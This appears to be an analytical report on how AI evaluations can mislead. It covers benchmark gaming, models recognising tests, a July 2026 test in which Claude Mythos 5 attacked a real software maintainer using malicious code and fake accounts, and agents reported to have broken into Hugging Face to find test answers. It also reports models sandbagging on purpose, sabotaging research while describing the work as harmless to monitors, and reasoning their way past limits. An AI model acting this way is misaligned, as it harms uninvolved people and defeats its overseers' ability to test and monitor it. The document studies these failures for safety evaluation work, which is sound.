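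Gray Swan could also check whether developers that buy its services improve more on its tests than on other organisations' tests. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for agents that break a test's rules or exceed its permitted scope. The Institute describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The two organisations measure different tasks, so their rates need not match, but it would be suspicious if a developer's rate fell steeply on Gray Swan's test but not at all on the Institute's.

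### Why no market corrects a score

The arbitrage argument does not apply to AI evaluations. A trader who knows that a share is overpriced can sell it short, which helps to bring the price down. If a researcher discovers that a model with a score of 80% deserves 60%, she cannot make a similar trade. She can publish her findings, but the score stays on the leaderboard until the organisers change it, and she may earn nothing for her work.

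Some people have a reason to correct scores. Cohere's researchers exposed practices that helped their competitors, and a company choosing a model may pay for a private test. But a developer has little reason to reveal a flaw in a test that raises its own score along with everyone else's, and a company that pays for a good test may keep the results private.

Financial markets would not fill the gap. Investors can bet against a developer's shares, but share prices depend on expected profits, which a dangerous ability could even increase if it were commercially useful. In a prediction market on a benchmark, traders would profit by forecasting the score the organisers will publish. If they expected contamination to raise a model's score from 60% to 80%, they would bet on 80%.

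Grossman and Stiglitz's point about the cost of information does apply. For the SWE-bench Verified audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, for a total of at least 828 reviews. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, which added 1,430 more. OpenAI published the results, so every other developer could use them for free. Nobody can expect to recover the cost of an audit by trading on a wrong score, so there will probably be too few audits unless developers, governments or charities pay for them.

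A correct public warning about an AI model can stay useful for months because no market price adjusts to it. If investors believe a forecast that a share will fall next month, the price changes at once, but a finding that a model can help make a weapon remains true until someone changes the model or its safeguards. However, nobody is forced to act on an accurate score, and a misleading one can last just as long.

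### What developers and testers can do

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the score of every variant and limit each developer to about three variants at a time. If the variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 11 points, a limit of three would cut the average gain due to luck from 22 points to 9. Scoring the chosen variant only on votes cast after it was chosen would remove that gain without any limit, but developers could still use the site to collect training data.

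Private questions protect a test against ordinary contamination, but they don't stay private indefinitely. When testers send a question to a model on its developer's computers, the developer receives it. Testers therefore need either an agreement that the developer won't keep or train on what they send, or a copy of the model to run themselves. They also need good security. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

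Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can examine the questions in a public benchmark, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-Bench Pro, but with a private one they have to trust the owner. A reasonable compromise is to publish some questions as examples, let a few independent experts inspect the rest, and release each set once it is retired. The Federal Reserve faces a similar choice over how much of its stress-test models to disclose.

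Replacing questions regularly limits the value of a leak. If testers replace a quarter of the questions every three months, each question lasts a year. The overlap between the old and new sets lets testers compare models over time, and a model that does much better on old questions than on equally hard new ones has probably benefited from a leak. But new questions don't prevent a developer from tuning a model to the test's general style. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask new questions every day, and the experiment with its data suggests that such tuning can still work.

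Outside testers help most against selective reporting, as long as they can publish results the developer dislikes. OpenAI advises outside testers to state exactly what claim they are testing and to give evidence that the result is valid, including checks for cheating and for refusals that hide what a model can do. They may still depend on the developer for access and payment, and they usually can't decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

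Developers can weaken the incentive at the threshold by making precautions increase gradually with the score. In the earlier example, the developer faced a $100 million cost if the model scored 52% but not if it scored 49%. If the cost instead rose by $2 million per percentage point, lowering the score by three points would save only $6 million. This works for precautions that can be scaled, such as the number of staff who monitor misuse, but not for irreversible decisions, such as releasing a model's parameters. For those, the developer could state in advance how many tests it will run and how it will combine the results, and let an outside tester apply the rule.

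## From 2024: how AI models respond to being evaluated

In 2024 Anthropic reported that during a test of finding information in a long text, its model Claude 3 Opus guessed that a sentence might be there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the first recorded sign of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that someone is testing it.

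Developers test models to predict how they will behave in use. If a model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test, the prediction can fail in the way the Lucas critique describes, because the rate of misconduct in a test is not a structural parameter.

A model can behave differently under evaluation without a motive like that of Lucas's brickmakers, who adjusted their output to make a better living. If training rewards good behaviour mostly on tasks that look like tests, it may reliably produce good behaviour only on such tasks. Ferrara compares the result to the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected an emissions test and changed the engine's settings to pass it. Volkswagen's engineers added that switch on purpose, but training can produce one in a model without anyone intending it.

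### A worked example

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes for real and 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

measured rate = 10% × (1 − a) + 1% × a.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks it is in real use and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate of misconduct is 8.2%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The developer could truthfully report that misconduct in its tests had dropped by about two thirds, but the model would still misbehave 10% of the time in real use, assuming it never mistakes real use for a test.

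A genuine improvement could give the same result. If the later version still recognised only 20% of tests but misbehaved in 3.25% of the cases it took to be real, testers would also measure 2.8%. As with the record of the 100 alarms, they can't work out two unknowns from one number.

Testers might try to separate the two by reading the model's reasoning and setting aside every run in which it mentions a test. This works only if the model mentions every test it recognises. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests but mentions only half of those. Of every 100 runs, 60 will contain no mention of a test, but the model will have recognised the test in 40 of them. The misconduct rate in the 60 runs will be 4%, which is closer than 2.8% to the true rate of 10% but still far below it.

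The example assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. It may behave worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt in a simulation. It may also do badly at a task it could have done well. Ferrara cites research in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored selectively low on tests of dangerous abilities while remaining competent at other tasks. Such a low score could keep a model below a capability threshold it should have crossed.

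### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models distinguish tests from real use. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used software tools to work through a task.

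Li and colleagues asked 12 models, most of them newer, the same kind of question, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They started with 20 versions of the question, four from Needham's study and 16 new. For each model they chose the best versions, up to five, because wording that worked well for one model could leave another scoring close to chance. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

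Part of these scores may reflect writing style. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, all six found Claude Opus 4.5's the least test-like. Which model had written a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the answers, although it should have explained none. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, but every model did much better than chance.

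A direct question also makes a model consider something it might otherwise have ignored. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Evidence on unprompted awareness comes mostly from the reasoning models write before answering. According to Li and colleagues, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed being in a test in up to a third of some runs. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. The worked example uses the same shares, so the change it assumes is realistic within one model's development. But Anthropic's figures count only what the model wrote, and the share of tests it recognised could have been higher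 throughout.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal activity. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, telling it in one that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity. They then checked whether the same difference distinguished ordinary conversations from questions in published tests. At each model's best layer, it scored above 0.7 on the same scale as before.

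However, the models hardly ever mentioned a test. Each model gave 3,000 answers to questions from a test of honesty, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign. The correlation never reached 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. The signal may partly measure length and style, which also differ between real conversations and test questions. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's silence as evidence that it has not recognised a test.

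According to a 2026 Anthropic system card cited by Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

### The hacking test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

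In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through software the target uses. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack did no real-world harm. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

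In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack without internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

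With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also had a section saying not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A test made up only of questions would have made the model's behaviour during a long task look far better than it was. Several other models showed the same gap between their answers and their actions, though for some of them it almost disappeared when the researchers changed the question.

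Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a file suggesting that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. In 12% it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a made-up world, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on with its task. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect, without direct evidence, that training had favoured whatever beliefs helped to complete tasks. If so, a statement that "this is only a test" may be an excuse for a plan the model was already following rather than the cause of its behaviour.

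### Two readings of a lower attack rate

To find out how common such attacks were, the researchers tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it.

| Model | Runs | Share in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
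| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but identified the test's purpose in 45% when the researchers asked it afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement.

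The models' stated reasons for not attacking support the view that better training explains the improvement. Mythos 5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, so it might have attacked even more often if attacking had been easier. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But a model might well give the same reasons if it suspected that its alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models with this suspicion generally did not attack, and concluded that the improvement could not confidently be credited to training.

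The size of the drop also suggests that some of the improvement is real. Suppose the newer models were as prone to attack as Mythos 5 when they failed to recognise a test, and never attacked when they did recognise it. To bring the rate down from 60% to 1%, Opus 5 would have had to recognise more than 98% of the tests, and Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise 99.5%. Recognition rates that high are possible, since a passing suspicion might be enough to change what a model does, but they seem unlikely.

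The low rates still may not hold elsewhere. In the replays of the July incident, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, although they had attacked in at most 1% of the new scenarios. The two measures differ because the replays began with an attack already under way and counted preparations for the next step. But if a model almost never starts an attack and often continues one, a developer cannot use a single rate of misconduct from the test to predict how it will behave in real use.

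UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. In 89% of runs it also stated, correctly, that the results from its software tools were fabricated. It might have attacked less if it had believed the internet was real, so the measured attack rate of 32% may be too high. Believing that the world is simulated can therefore raise the measured rate, while suspecting an alignment test can lower it, even though both count as recognising a test.

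This doesn't make Astra's attacks harmless. They were outside its instructions even in a simulation, and in July Mythos 5 had attacked a real person whom it believed to be simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports signs of such a belief in 0.76% of the company's internal use. They recommend that testers count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, though good behaviour deserves less weight when the model says it is in a test.

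### Writing about AI as training data

Evaluations can also affect future models, because developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes published tests, reports of AI misconduct and fiction about hostile machines. A later model could learn from this text to recognise tests, making the tests less informative. It could also learn that AI systems are expected to misbehave, and misbehave as a result, which would make the warnings self-fulfilling.

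*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described this second possibility and cited an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking (gaming a score) made it more likely to reward hack. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale by training four versions of a model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

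One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most writing about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems either misbehaving or behaving well when the stakes were high. The researchers gave each version questions that described a scenario and two possible actions, and recorded how often it picked the bad one. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503.

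| Training text | Bad choices, questions like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misconduct all depicted an AI system choosing badly, but they raised the rate of bad choices by only six points, and not at all on the other questions. As a forecast, they made the behavior they described more likely, but the effect was much too weak to make the forecast come true.

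Removing most writing about AI had a larger effect, which suggests that existing text does some harm. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing along with the warnings, so the experiment can't show that the warnings caused the harm.

Before releasing a model, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. After this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version made bad choices 34% of the time and the version with good examples 9%. The version trained on extra accounts of misconduct also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on more examples of it, though they also found that some other ways of adding such documents did lasting damage.

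All these figures come from multiple-choice questions. Mythos 5 gave good answers about the maintainer and attacked anyway, so a model that picks the right option may not act on it during a long task. The good examples helped enough to be worth testing in larger models and on real tasks. The case for keeping quiet about AI misconduct is much weaker, because adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI and doesn't require anyone to stop publishing warnings.

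### Keeping tests out of training

Developers can still remove particular tests from the training text. This stops a model from memorising the questions and may remove some of the clues it would use to recognise them. In their experiment, Tice and colleagues discarded about 9% of the documents to filter out AI-related text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that such filtering may make a model less capable, and suggests training a separate version, under tighter safety measures, to help with alignment research.

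Filtering is unlikely to prevent evaluation awareness, because models don't need to have read about a test to recognise one. Much of their later training consists of tasks that a program marks, and these resemble tests. Li and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3, after training meant only to improve its abilities, began to reason about how it was being assessed. Heidari and colleagues followed two open models through successive stages of training. The internal difference between tests and real use was already there after the first stage, when the models had only learned to predict text. It became clearer once they had learned from examples of good answers, and changed little after that.

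### Realistic tests and records of real use

If models recognise tests by their artificial features, testers can try to remove those features. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up whose runs the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. In the worked example, the measured rate comes within one percentage point of the true 10% only if the model recognises no more than about 11% of tests. Newer models have tended to recognise tests better, so a set-up that keeps recognition this low for one generation may fail to do so for the next.

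Realistic tests can also put people at risk, as the July exercise did by giving Mythos 5 access to the real internet. According to Anthropic, the Institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. That is safer, but simulated websites give a model more evidence that it is being tested. People who test for dangerous behaviour will often have to accept some artificiality and report how much of it the model detected.

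Li and colleagues describe another approach, from OpenAI, in which testers remove the last answer from a real conversation and have the new model write its own, so the setting is almost entirely genuine. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how much a conversation looked like a test, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible.

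Developers can also monitor what a model does after release, much as researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. But if a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, developers must check about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and by then it has already happened. For a model that could do irreversible harm, monitoring can support testing before release but can't replace it.

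A monitor that relies on the model's own explanation may also miss the misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. The AI Security Institute separately tested whether models would sabotage research. In 65% of the runs in which an earlier model, Mythos Preview, continued sabotage already under way, it planned sabotage in its reasoning but presented its work as harmless. Monitors therefore need to check a model's actions, such as which accounts it created and what code it sent.

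### Looking inside the model

Researchers could use internal signals to help settle the dispute over the newer Claude models. They can weaken a signal associated with tests while the model works, then see whether its behaviour changes. In the worked example, if weakening the signal cut recognition from 80% to 20%, the measured rate would rise from 2.8% to 8.2%. If the model had really improved, the rate would stay close to 2.8%. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing such signals altered safety-related behaviour.

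The method is not yet precise enough to give a reliable figure for real use. Heidari and colleagues could make models talk more about tests by strengthening the signal. Weakening it did not consistently make them talk less, though they had rarely mentioned tests to begin with. Large changes also damaged the models, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers. A rise in misconduct after such a change might therefore come from the damage. Testers can check for this by making equally large changes in random directions and comparing the results.

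The check also requires access to the model's internal workings. Anyone can run it on an open-weight model, but an outside tester needs the developer's permission to run it on Claude or GPT models.
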